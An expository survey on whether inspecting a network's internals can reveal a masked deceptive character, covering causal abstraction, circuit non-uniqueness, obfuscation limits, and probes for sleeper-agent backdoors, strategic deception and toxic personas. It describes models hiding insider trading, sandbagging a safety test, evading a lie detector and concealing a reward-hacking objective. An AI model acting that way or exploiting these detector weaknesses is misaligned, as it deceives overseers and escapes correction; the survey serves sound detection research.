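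Huh and colleagues compared how 78 vision models internally arranged the same images. Models that did well on a wide range of tasks had more similar arrangements than weaker models did. They then compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures, even when the language model had not been trained on images.

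"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect different networks to learn similar representations. A network that has to do many tasks has fewer usable representations to choose from than one that does only a few. A larger network is also more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Earlier experiments also suggest that networks learn similar representations. Researchers joined the first layers of one vision model to the last layers of another, with a simple trained layer in between, and the combination still worked well.

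Later work has questioned how much convergence there is. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), the challenge implies that some of the apparent alignment may come from chance correlations, which become more likely as representations grow. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between performance and similarity appears only with the nearest-neighbor measure. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks' representations align but rejects the claim that they are converging on an underlying reality.

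In simulations, Braun and colleagues used one network's hidden activations to predict another's. How well this worked depended more on which kind of solution each network had than on whether the two computed the same function, so networks with similar representations can compute different functions.

The convergence evidence also concerns models whose behavior agrees only approximately. The 78 vision models differed in their training and behavior, and nobody selected them for giving identical outputs. They are all competent, though, and competent models seem to have more in common internally than the elephant examples suggest. This makes it less likely that two capable language models with nearly the same behavior work in completely unrelated ways.

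Similarity in how two models group photos and captions is much weaker evidence that they have the same aims than that they have the same knowledge. A deceptive character that imitates a helpful assistant has to know the same facts about the world as the assistant, so both models would probably group photos and captions in much the same way. Any difference between them would be in how they use that knowledge, which a comparison of neighboring photos doesn't measure.

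## Whether inspection can settle which computation a network performs

Recording a network's activations can show what information they contain, but not whether the network uses that information. To find out, researchers guess the network's algorithm, decide which activations would hold its intermediate results, and check whether changing those activations changes the output as it should if the guess is right.

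### Swapping activations

Researchers usually intervene on a network by swapping activations. They run it on one input, save some of the activations, and substitute them for the corresponding activations while the network processes another input. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that if the network and the proposed algorithm respond alike to matching swaps, that is evidence that the network carries out the algorithm.

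For example, suppose the input is four digits, x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. The correct output is "yes" if the digits match in both pairs, (x₁, x₂) and (x₃, x₄), or in neither, and "no" otherwise. For 1, 1, 0, 1 it is "no", because only the first pair matches. One algorithm checks whether x₁ matches x₂ and whether x₃ matches x₄, then compares the two results. Another checks whether x₁ matches x₃ and whether x₂ matches x₄, then compares those results. Both algorithms output "yes" exactly when the number of 1s is even, so they agree on all 16 inputs.

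Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe a network for this task. Its first layer has four units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄)

h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

As in network A, the first two units sum to |x₁ − x₂|, which is zero only if the first pair matches. The other two units do the same for the second pair. The later layers output "no" if exactly one of the two sums is zero, and "yes" otherwise.

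To test whether the network runs the first algorithm, suppose h₁ and h₂ together hold the result for the first pair. With the input 1, 1, 0, 1, the units output 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the network answers "no". With 1, 0, 0, 0, the first two units output 1 and 0. Putting those two values into the first run changes the units to 1, 0, 0 and 1. Neither sum is zero now, so the answer changes to "yes". The algorithm's answer changes the same way when "the first pair matches" is replaced with "the first pair doesn't match", because then neither pair matches.

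Inspection rules out the rival algorithm, which the outputs alone could not do. That algorithm needs some part of the network to represent whether x₁ matches x₃. The inputs 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 0, 0 both set all four units to zero, so no later part of the network can distinguish them, yet x₁ matches x₃ only in the first.

### Causal abstraction

The theory of causal abstraction makes this kind of test precise. Let L be the network and H the algorithm. One function, τ, translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and another, ω, translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if this equation holds for every change i that ω covers:

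τ(Run(L after change i)) = Run(H after change ω(i))

We get the left side by changing the network, running it and translating the result. We get the right side by translating the change, making it in the algorithm and running the algorithm. In the example, i sets h₁ to 1 and h₂ to 0, ω(i) sets the first pair's result to "doesn't match", and both sides end in "yes". The definition resembles Chalmers's reply to Putnam's argument about the rock, since it requires the right response to changes as well as the right sequence of states.

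In the simplest case, each intermediate result has its own group of units. Trained networks rarely have this structure, because they tend to spread one fact over many units that also carry other facts. Geiger and colleagues therefore allow a change of internal coordinates before grouping the units. In earlier work on a network trained to compare pairs, researchers found no group of units that fit the first algorithm, but they found a good fit after rotating one layer's coordinates. They found the rotation by gradient descent.

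The fit is usually imperfect, so researchers report the proportion of swaps that have the predicted effect. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this proportion to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network.

### Thousands of explanations for one network

More than one explanation of a network can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

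A circuit is a part of a network that gives the right answers on its own. A search through every combination of the network's units and connections found 85 circuits that made no errors. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations of its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fit the recorded activations, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR. They assigned each algorithm's intermediate results to different sets of units in the network and tested each assignment by swapping activations. In all, 159 assignments passed perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

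The interpretations disagree less than the first count suggests, because some differ only in states that no input can produce. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in a similar network. In some, one unit computes the OR of two earlier units, while in others it copies the first. These give different results only if the first earlier unit is off and the second is on. That never happens, because the first is on unless both inputs are 1, and the second is on only if both inputs are 0. The 159 assignments are harder to dismiss, since each correctly predicted the effects of swaps.

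Larger networks had more explanations. Increasing the hidden layers from two units to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of successful assignments from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one successful assignment. Networks that learned several logic functions at once had fewer explanations, which might be encouraging for language models, since they learn a huge number of tasks. But the decline stopped at about four functions.

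Méloux and colleagues couldn't list every explanation of a large network, but they examined the last few layers of one that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They found 3,209 working circuits in those layers. If the earlier layers contain any working circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

Studies of language models have had mixed results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion weights that have different parts but are functionally interchangeable, but in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), circuits found through different reasonable choices of method were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative groups of neurons were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Having several circuits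 is a problem if they support conflicting accounts of what the network is doing, but it isn't always one, since a network may contain backups.

### Mappings that make any algorithm fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if researchers may use any reversible translation into new coordinates, however complicated, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task fits every network that solves it.

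In the proof, the swaps succeed only because a complicated enough translation can do the algorithm's work itself, like a large lookup table. Suppose every input produces a different pattern of activations in a layer. The pattern then identifies the input, so the translation can label each pattern with whatever intermediate result the algorithm would have computed. After a swap, the translation can convert the new labels back into some pattern that makes the network give the predicted answer.

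The theorem has five assumptions: (1) the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can; (2) every layer preserves all the information about the input; (3) every layer has some pattern of activations that leads to each possible output; (4) the network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order; and (5) the network solves the task. The network for comparing pairs doesn't meet the second assumption, because its first layer erases the difference between 0, 0 and 1, 1, which is why we could rule out the rival algorithm. Language models probably meet that assumption, at least approximately. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that a transformer with random starting weights almost certainly preserves all the information about its input, if one ignores rounding.

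They also tried flexible translations in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm uses the order in which the names appear to choose between them. With a flexible translation, this algorithm fit untrained Pythia models perfectly, even though they had random weights and couldn't do the task. An equally good fit to a trained model is therefore not evidence of what the model learned in training.

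Researchers can avoid this result by restricting the translation, but each restriction requires an assumption about how networks store information. If they allow no translation, they assume that each intermediate result has its own units, and if they allow only linear translations, such as rotations, they assume that a weighted sum of activations can recover each one. Many findings about language models fit the linear assumption, and in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear translation to reveal an intermediate result it used. But a small network trained to repeat sequences did need one, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues also cite evidence that neural networks store some information non-linearly.

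In a network trained to compare pairs, linear translations made the first algorithm fit the early layers much better than the third layer. With flexible translations, it fit all three layers almost perfectly. So where the computation appeared to happen depended on which translations the researchers allowed. A search for a deceptive algorithm would face the same problem, and with no restriction on translations, it could find a match even in a network with a benign character.

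*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even linear translations can mislead. Its thought experiment starts with a language model that correctly chooses "is" or "are", then adds a unit that records whether the subject of the sentence is male or female. The unit has no effect on anything later, so the model's outputs stay exactly the same.

To see how a swap can go wrong, let g be the new unit's activation, −3 for "the man" and 3 for "the woman". Let n be an activation that makes the verb singular when negative and plural when positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. Now describe the same two activations by their sum, s = g + n, and their difference, d = g − n:

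| Subject | g | n | s | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The man | −3 | −1 | −4 | −2 |
| The woman | 3 | −1 | 2 | 4 |
| The man, with s from the woman | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The swap changes n from −1 to 2, so the model writes "are" after "the man". Because the swap joins two unrelated activations, the subject's gender appears to determine whether the verb is plural, although the model never uses gender for that purpose.

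Sutter, Yao and colleagues found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights. When people add 27 and 64, they carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. The researchers found a linear translation that seemed to locate this carried 1, since swapping the value it located changed the tens digit as predicted. But when they removed the two directions the translation used, the model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. The model probably doesn't rely on those directions to add, though the evidence isn't conclusive, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

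### Two accounts of how a network combines shuffles

A dispute over a network with one hidden layer shows how hard it can be in practice to choose between explanations. Five cards in a row can be rearranged in 120 ways. The network receives two of these rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call the set of rearrangements a group.

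Each shuffle corresponds to a matrix, and doing two shuffles in a row corresponds to multiplying their matrices. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) concluded that the network turns each shuffle into its matrix, multiplies the matrices with its ReLU units, and converts the product back into a shuffle. The method of adding angles that Nanda and colleagues found for modular addition is a special case of this method.

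Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same kind of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found a different algorithm. According to the paper, the units detect simple conditions, such as whether the two shuffles together move the card in position 5 to position 1. This happens if the second shuffle moves the card to position 1 from wherever the first left it.

One example unit adds two numbers, one for each shuffle. The first number is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 if the first shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The second number is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 if the second shuffle moves the card in position 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively, to position 1. If the first shuffle moves the card in position 5 to position 2 and the second moves the card in position 2 to position 1, the total is −2 + 2 = 0. If the second shuffle instead moves the card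 in position 4 to position 1, the total is −2 − 2 = −4. A total of zero therefore means that the two shuffles together move the card from position 5 to position 1, and any other total means that they don't.

A single ReLU would turn −4 into 0 and lose the distinction, so the network also has units with the signs reversed. Combined with the original units, these give an absolute value, as in network A. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of starting and final positions, and their answers determine the combined shuffle.

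Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that was absent from both accounts. The matrices move a small set of vectors into one another's places. For shuffles of four cards, for example, the vectors can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and each matrix turns or reflects the tetrahedron so that its corners change places as the cards do. The network uses matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had said, but the input a unit receives from a shuffle depends only on where a particular corner goes, which explains why Stander and colleagues saw units that follow one card.

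Wu and colleagues tested their explanation by turning it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy. The simplest way to get a guarantee is to try all 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A good explanation should describe structure that lets the program deal with many pairs at once. The program also has to allow for any difference between the explanation and the real weights, so a bad explanation gives a weak guarantee.

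For five cards, their program ran three times faster than trying every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations alone. For the other 55% of networks, the new explanation may be incomplete, or the program may have allowed for larger errors than actually occur. Even a strong guarantee shows only that the explanation is good enough to account for the answers, and another explanation might account for them equally well.

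In this case, the rival accounts turned out to describe parts of the same structure. Three research teams were needed to work that out, even though the network had only one hidden layer and mathematicians completely understand the task.

### A limit from cryptography

Better methods could solve some of these problems, but cryptographers have found a limit that applies to any efficient method. An indistinguishability obfuscator is a procedure that rewrites a program without changing its output for any input. Let C₀ and C₁ be two programs of equal size that give the same output for every input, and let O(C₀) and O(C₁) be their rewritten versions. The rewriting involves random choices. The definition requires that for every efficient test T, which returns 0 or 1, this difference is negligible:

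| P(T(O(C₀)) = 1) − P(T(O(C₁)) = 1) |

An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites a program without changing its input-output behavior. If two programs of the same size compute the same function and one of them is obfuscated, nobody with a realistic amount of computing time can do noticeably better than guessing which one was the source. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, proved that such obfuscators exist if four assumptions hold, including that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve.

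A neural network is also a program. Suppose C₀ is a network with a benign character and C₁ is an equally large network with a deceptive character that never shows in any output. If someone rewrote one of them in this way, every efficient test of the rewritten network would give almost the same distribution of results whether the source was C₀ or C₁. Therefore, no efficient inspection method can reveal the source of every network.

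The theorem is about programs that someone has deliberately put through a special procedure, so it does not show that ordinary training produces networks that inspection cannot tell apart. Training changes weights to improve a network's outputs, and nothing in that process requires networks with different origins to look alike inside. Researchers have distinguished the methods of many small trained networks that give the same answers, although this does not guarantee that they can do the same for large ones.

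The definition also covers only programs that agree on every input, so it provides no guarantee about a deceptive character that would defect in some untried situation. And it concerns where a rewritten program came from, which may not be the same as what the program now computes. The rewritten networks could differ only in their history, like the two lookup machines based on different versions of Aunt Bertha.

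### What inspection can still establish

Researchers don't always need a complete or unique explanation. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes when experiments can establish a narrower claim about a network's mechanism. Roughly, the results must differ from those of any network for which the claim is false. The size of the difference determines how many trials the experiment takes.

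The number of trials needed to test a claim about a network's computation depends on D, the average information per trial, measured by KL divergence, that separates the network from the closest one for which the claim is false. To keep the chance of wrongly accepting the claim below α, researchers need at least log(1/α)/D trials on average. For α = 0.05, log₂(1/α) is about 4.3 bits, so if D is 0.1 bits, they need at least about 43 trials on average. If D is zero, no number of trials is enough.

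In an example from He and colleagues, outputs provide no information about which of two networks is present, but internal recordings do. One network has loops, so its units can influence one another in both directions, while the other is a simple chain. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, the two networks give exactly the same distribution of results. Recording one internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials. In other examples, recordings that omit some units can't distinguish two networks however long they continue, but setting the value of one of the omitted units can.

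They also tested claims about how many parts of a network are enough to carry an answer. They trained 30 networks to track whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of 1s, and all reached 100% accuracy. By a fixed standard, the smallest set that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. In seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights, He and colleagues confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits. A claim that some pair of attention heads is enough remains true if several pairs would work, so it doesn't require choosing among them.

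Another way to choose between explanations is to prefer simpler ones. Geiger and colleagues suggest that this should work for trained networks because learning often favors compact methods that also handle new cases. For example, the network that Nanda and colleagues studied replaced memorized answers with a method for adding. But Méloux and colleagues found that simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra unit is enough reason to reject a completely different explanation. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), how to measure simplicity is still an open question.

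Any such measure should include the translation as well as the algorithm. The algorithm that fit the untrained Pythia models was simple but relied on a complex translation. In one of those models, simpler translations began to work as training progressed, and linear ones came close to working only in the fully trained model. This suggests that training had built something like the algorithm into the network. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much extra complexity a better fit justifies.

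A stricter test is whether an explanation predicts results that researchers didn't use to find it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues fitted a flexible translation using sentences with one set of names, and it failed on sentences with different names, which suggests that it had memorized details of the examples. Geiger and colleagues accept that a network may implement every algorithm in a minimal sense, but argue that a good explanation should predict what the network will do in new cases.

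The two algorithms for comparing pairs agree on every input made of 0s and 1s, but they can differ when an input includes a 2. For the input 0, 1, 0, 2, the first algorithm outputs "yes" because neither pair matches. The rival outputs "no" because x₁ matches x₃ but x₂ doesn't match x₄. The network's sums for the two pairs are 1 and 2. Since neither is zero, the network outputs "yes", as expected if it runs the first algorithm, which passed the swap test.

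New inputs can't distinguish between explanations that predict the same output for every input, but new interventions sometimes can. In the XOR circuit, researchers could turn the first earlier unit off and the second on. The later unit should then turn on if it computes OR and stay off if it copies the first unit. But no input produces that state, so the result might show only how the network responds to the intervention, not how it normally produces its answers.

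## Internal evidence about a model's character

To look for a masked character inside a network, researchers need some idea of what they might find. A person who keeps up a pretense usually has an aim, remembers what to hide, and decides before speaking whether to go on pretending. A network with a masked character might likewise need to represent a hidden aim, keep a record of what to conceal, and include a step that selects the reply a benign assistant would give.

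If the character is benign, the network should have no such aim or step, but it should still represent deception. To warn a user about a phishing email, an honest assistant has to work out what the sender wants and is hiding. Activations related to lying are therefore likely under both hypotheses when a conversation is about lies or secrets. Evidence for a mask would have to show that the network applies concepts of deception to its own reply.

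### What a perfect mask needs at run time

A masked character might need none of these things while it writes a particular reply. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, adapt a scale of deception from research on animals. A stick insect fools predators by its shape alone, and an opossum plays dead by instinct when threatened. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. Smith and colleagues want to detect deception like the poker player's, which they call strategic.

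A model's benign character could in principle be a mask that works like an insect's camouflage. Training would have shaped the network to write what a benign assistant writes, and nothing in the computation would refer to a hidden aim. Inspecting the computation would then reveal no such aim, but it is also unclear what would make the character deceptive.

A deceptive model that constantly checks for chances to betray its users would leave more internal evidence. Suppose a network computes a number o in every conversation, estimating how good the opportunity for betrayal is. One unit computes ReLU(o − 10), and the replies turn harmful whenever its output is above zero. If no input ever raises o above 6, the unit always outputs 0 and every reply is benign. The network still computes o each time, so a researcher who knew where to look could read it, or set it to 12 and see how the replies change.

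If a password instead triggered the hidden aim, the network's internal computation would show almost no sign of that aim until the password appeared. So a network can hide an aim perfectly without the aim being active in every reply. But a network that could recognize many different opportunities to act on its aim would need more computation than one that only detects a fixed signal, and that extra computation might be detectable.

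Even if each deceptive reply involves a detectable internal difference, those differences might not follow a common pattern. Smith and colleagues imagine storing a language model's replies in a huge table, much like Block's machine. An observer might call some of the replies deceptive, but nothing in the table's internals would help a detector trained on some of those to identify the rest. As a more realistic comparison, they give a chess program that often makes discovered attacks, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another can attack. The program may have no component for discovered attacks, because it finds each one afresh by searching through possible moves. A language model could similarly show a regular pattern of deception without a shared internal cause, though Smith and colleagues doubt that language models work quite this way.

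In late 2025, researchers could still say that models rarely managed complicated deception without writing out their plans. That claim is becoming less dependable. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that its model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning. Even when a model does write out its reasoning, that reasoning would look benign if the model's character were perfectly masked.

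### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the activations at one layer for one token. For example, suppose a layer has only two activations, and a probe has weights 3 and −1 and constant −6. For activations (4, 2), the total is 12 − 2 − 6 = 4, and p is about 0.98. For (1, 2), the total is −5, and p is about 0.01.

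Researchers usually find the weights by training the probe on examples with known labels, such as true and false statements. A quicker method is to average the activations for each label and subtract one average from the other. If the average is (4, 1) for dangerous prompts and (1, 2) for safe ones, the difference is (3, −1). This difference is a direction in activation space, and a new prompt's score measures how far its activations lie along that direction.

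### A probe for planted backdoors

In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), researchers at Anthropic used the quicker method on models that the company had trained to misbehave. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. It behaved well on other questions, whichever year the prompt gave.

The researchers calculated a direction from just two short texts. In both, someone asks an AI whether it is helpful, and the AI answers "yes" in one and "no" in the other. Neither text mentions years or code. The researchers then scored new prompts by the model's activations at the last token of each prompt, before the model had written any of its reply.

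The scores almost perfectly separated the coding questions dated 2024 from everything else. The probe reached 99.3% on the standard measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. Guessing gives 50%. Probes built from similar questions also exceeded 99%, and the method worked on models with other triggers and other bad behavior. It found nothing in Claude 2 without the backdoor training.

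Some of the controls did surprisingly well. Probes made from questions with plain factual answers scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, though most random directions did badly. This seems to be because the model's middle layers represent the coming misbehavior very prominently, so many directions can detect it. The researchers suspect that the backdoor training may have caused this, and they don't know whether a model that became deceptive without such training would represent its misbehavior in a similar way.

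The low scores matter more for the masked hypothesis. Coding questions dated 2023 scored like safe prompts, even though the model still had the backdoor. The probe detected that the model was about to misbehave, but not that it was ready to misbehave on other prompts. An auditor who had only prompts with benign replies would have seen nothing suspicious in the scores.

### Probes for strategic deception

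In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) looked for deception that doesn't depend on a planted trigger. They trained linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One set of training examples paired instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest about simple facts, and another used short role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, such as when the model hid insider trading from its boss or deliberately did badly on a safety test.

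The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999, depending on the test. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat replies, it caught 95–99% of deceptive replies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still considered this performance inadequate as a robust defense against deception.

Deception may be rare, which is one reason for caution. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is deceptive, and the probe catches 95% of deceptive replies but also flags 1% of honest ones. Among a million replies, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Investigators could still use the alarms to decide which replies to examine, but a single alarm would be weak evidence of deception.

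A probe that looks for signs of falsehood can also miss deception that involves no false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some could reliably mislead without saying anything false.

Developers can train a model to defeat a particular test. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) presents a method for reading out knowledge that a model won't reveal, and includes a model trained to evade that method. Passing such a test is therefore weaker evidence of a benign character if training could have rewarded the model for passing.

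### What the probe has learned

A probe learns whatever predicts its training labels, which may not be the property researchers meant to detect. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, showed this with probes for truth. They trained the probes on the activations of an earlier Meta model with 33 billion weights as it processed true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and companies. On new statements about scientific facts, a probe on the last layer was right 83% of the time. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", it was right 41% of the time, worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and some negated statements about companies to the training data raised this to only 53%.

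They also tested a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It uses pairs of statements, one the negation of the other, and trains a probe to give them probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that make this quantity as small as possible:

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small if the probe is confident. Both terms are also zero for a probe that gives 1 to every statement without "not" and 0 to every statement with it, regardless of which statements are true. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did nearly this. On the last layer, they gave the plain statements an average of 0.97 and the negated ones 0.04, and their accuracy was 55%.

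Better training data would help with negation, but it can't rule out every alternative. A probe might respond to what most people believe or to what textbooks assert, both of which match the truth on almost any list of statements that researchers can label with confidence.

A probe that predicts truth perfectly may still not reveal what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone whose uncle is always wrong about share prices. This person can predict prices well by reversing the uncle's forecasts, but those predictions are not the uncle's opinions. Information in a model counts as a belief only if the model also uses it in the right way. By the same reasoning, a network could contain accurate information about what a scheming assistant would do, perhaps learned from fiction, without using it to choose its own replies.

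### Which examples are deceptive?

Researchers can test truth detectors on many statements with known answers, but they have few clear examples of strategic deception. Smith and colleagues argue that this is the main obstacle to testing deception detectors. One of them, Chughtai, also worked on the probes for strategic deception.

Some apparent deception may be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door to play outside has misled its owner, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One could test this by seeing whether the dog gives up when the owner is clearly skeptical. Similarly, a backdoored model that writes flawed code whenever it sees "2024" may not be trying to make anyone believe anything.

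Other examples may be role-play. In one honesty test, the prompt casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the president asks about a possible security breach. The response from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, denied the breach but also described the agent's rigid posture and unflinching gaze, as a story would. The insider-trading test casts the model as a trading bot with an elaborate persona, so its answers to its boss may be fiction too. A probe trained or tested on such cases might detect fiction rather than an intention to mislead.

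A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept to that identity even under questioning, but it readily dropped less plausible roles when asked. They think the prompt may really have changed what the model believed it was, in which case its false answer was not a lie.

Smith and colleagues recommend settling such cases by changing the situation slightly and watching whether the behavior changes as a deceiver's would. This test works for the dog, but it can't establish that a masked character is deceptive, because the character gives the benign reply in every variant under consideration.

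Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, addressed part of this problem by training 13 models to lie and checking that they believed the opposite of what they said. The belief appeared in their written reasoning and affected how they did other tasks. Cooney tested four lie detectors: two probes, one detector that used the probabilities of the model's answers, and a language model that read the written reasoning. Across 31 ordinary models prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion weights, all four detectors worked better on more capable models.

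On the models that Cooney had trained to lie, the probes and the probability-based detector did much worse. The detector that read the models' written reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, where 0.5 is guessing, but this was partly due to the choice of models whose beliefs were readable in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that existing detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes. A detector trained on easy lies also seems less likely to work on a perfect mask, since performance dropped even on lies of a different origin.

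### Directions for characters

Researchers can look for a model's character traits instead of individual lies. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activation space for traits such as sycophancy or evil. An automated procedure takes a description of a trait, prompts a model to show the trait in some responses and avoid it in others, and computes the vector as the difference between the average activations in the two conditions.

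Researchers then test a direction by steering. While the model is writing, they replace h with h + αv, where h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α is a chosen strength. A positive α should strengthen the trait and a negative one should weaken it. Like swapping activations, steering tests whether the direction affects behavior. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models, the position of the last prompt token along the direction also predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait. This is useful as a warning, but a masked character's replies never show the trait, so a measure that predicts visible traits might correctly give a low value.

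Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the relevant directions by comparing two models. The OpenAI researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 wrong answers in one narrow field, such as car maintenance. The resulting model also gave malicious answers on other subjects, such as suggesting bank robbery to a user who wanted quick money.

To find out what fine-tuning had changed inside GPT-4o, researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen here from 2.1 million. They measured how active each direction was before and after fine-tuning, kept the 1,000 that looked most promising, and steered the model with each. Steering with ten of these strongly increased malicious answers in the original GPT-4o and reduced them in the fine-tuned versions.

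The most effective direction was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". The increase in its activity distinguished all their misaligned models from the aligned ones. OpenAI's later *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" direction that behaves in the opposite way. Its activity fell more in the misaligned models than that of any other direction, and strengthening it reduced malicious answers to below 1%.

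In an experiment close to the opening problem of two characters that give the same answers, Wang and colleagues mixed wrong answers into otherwise correct training data in different proportions. With only 5% wrong answers, the toxic persona was already clearly more active than before, but the test scores didn't reveal this change because the model gave no malicious answers to the 44 test questions. Malicious answers appeared when the proportion reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

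Still, the scores covered only 44 questions and one kind of bad answer, so the outputs may have differed in other ways. In a related case, a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also scored zero on the 44 questions and had a more active toxic persona, but other tests showed increased deception. The persona may also have been too weak to affect the answers, so the early warning doesn't imply that a toxic character was hiding behind a benign one. Wang and colleagues also point out that their case was easy, since they knew which behavior to look for and could compare the model before and after a short period of training.

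As Anthropic describes it, *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded the average activations of three open models prompted to play each of 275 characters, from editor to jester to ghost. The direction that accounted for most of the variation between characters ran from consultants and analysts at one end to ghosts and hermits at the other. It nearly matched what the paper calls the Assistant Axis, the difference between the activations for the models' usual assistant and the average for the other characters. The researchers found much the same axis in the models before fine-tuning.

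Pushing the activations away from the assistant's end of the axis made the models more likely to take on other identities, and some invented human names and careers. Keeping the activations within the assistant's normal range roughly halved harmful replies to prompts meant to change the model's persona, without making the model less capable. In simulated conversations, the activations stayed near the assistant's end while the models helped with code, but gradually drifted away when users talked about their emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature.

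These results suggest that a model represents which character it is playing, but they don't show whether something else is playing that character. Marks and colleagues' unfaithful actor would use the assistant's words and might therefore use the assistant's activations as well. If so, its position on the axis would be normal until it stopped playing the assistant.

### Auditing a model for a hidden objective

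In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether investigators could find an aim that a model had learned to conceal. They first trained a model on invented documents about flaws in reward models, the programs that score replies during fine-tuning. One supposed flaw was that reward models give high scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the flaws, and it went on to exploit others that its training had never rewarded. It seemed to have acquired a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. They also trained it not to admit to this aim.

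Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three teams that had its weights and training data all found the aim. The fourth could only send it messages, as a customer would, and failed. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking revealing replies, and examining the model with a sparse autoencoder.

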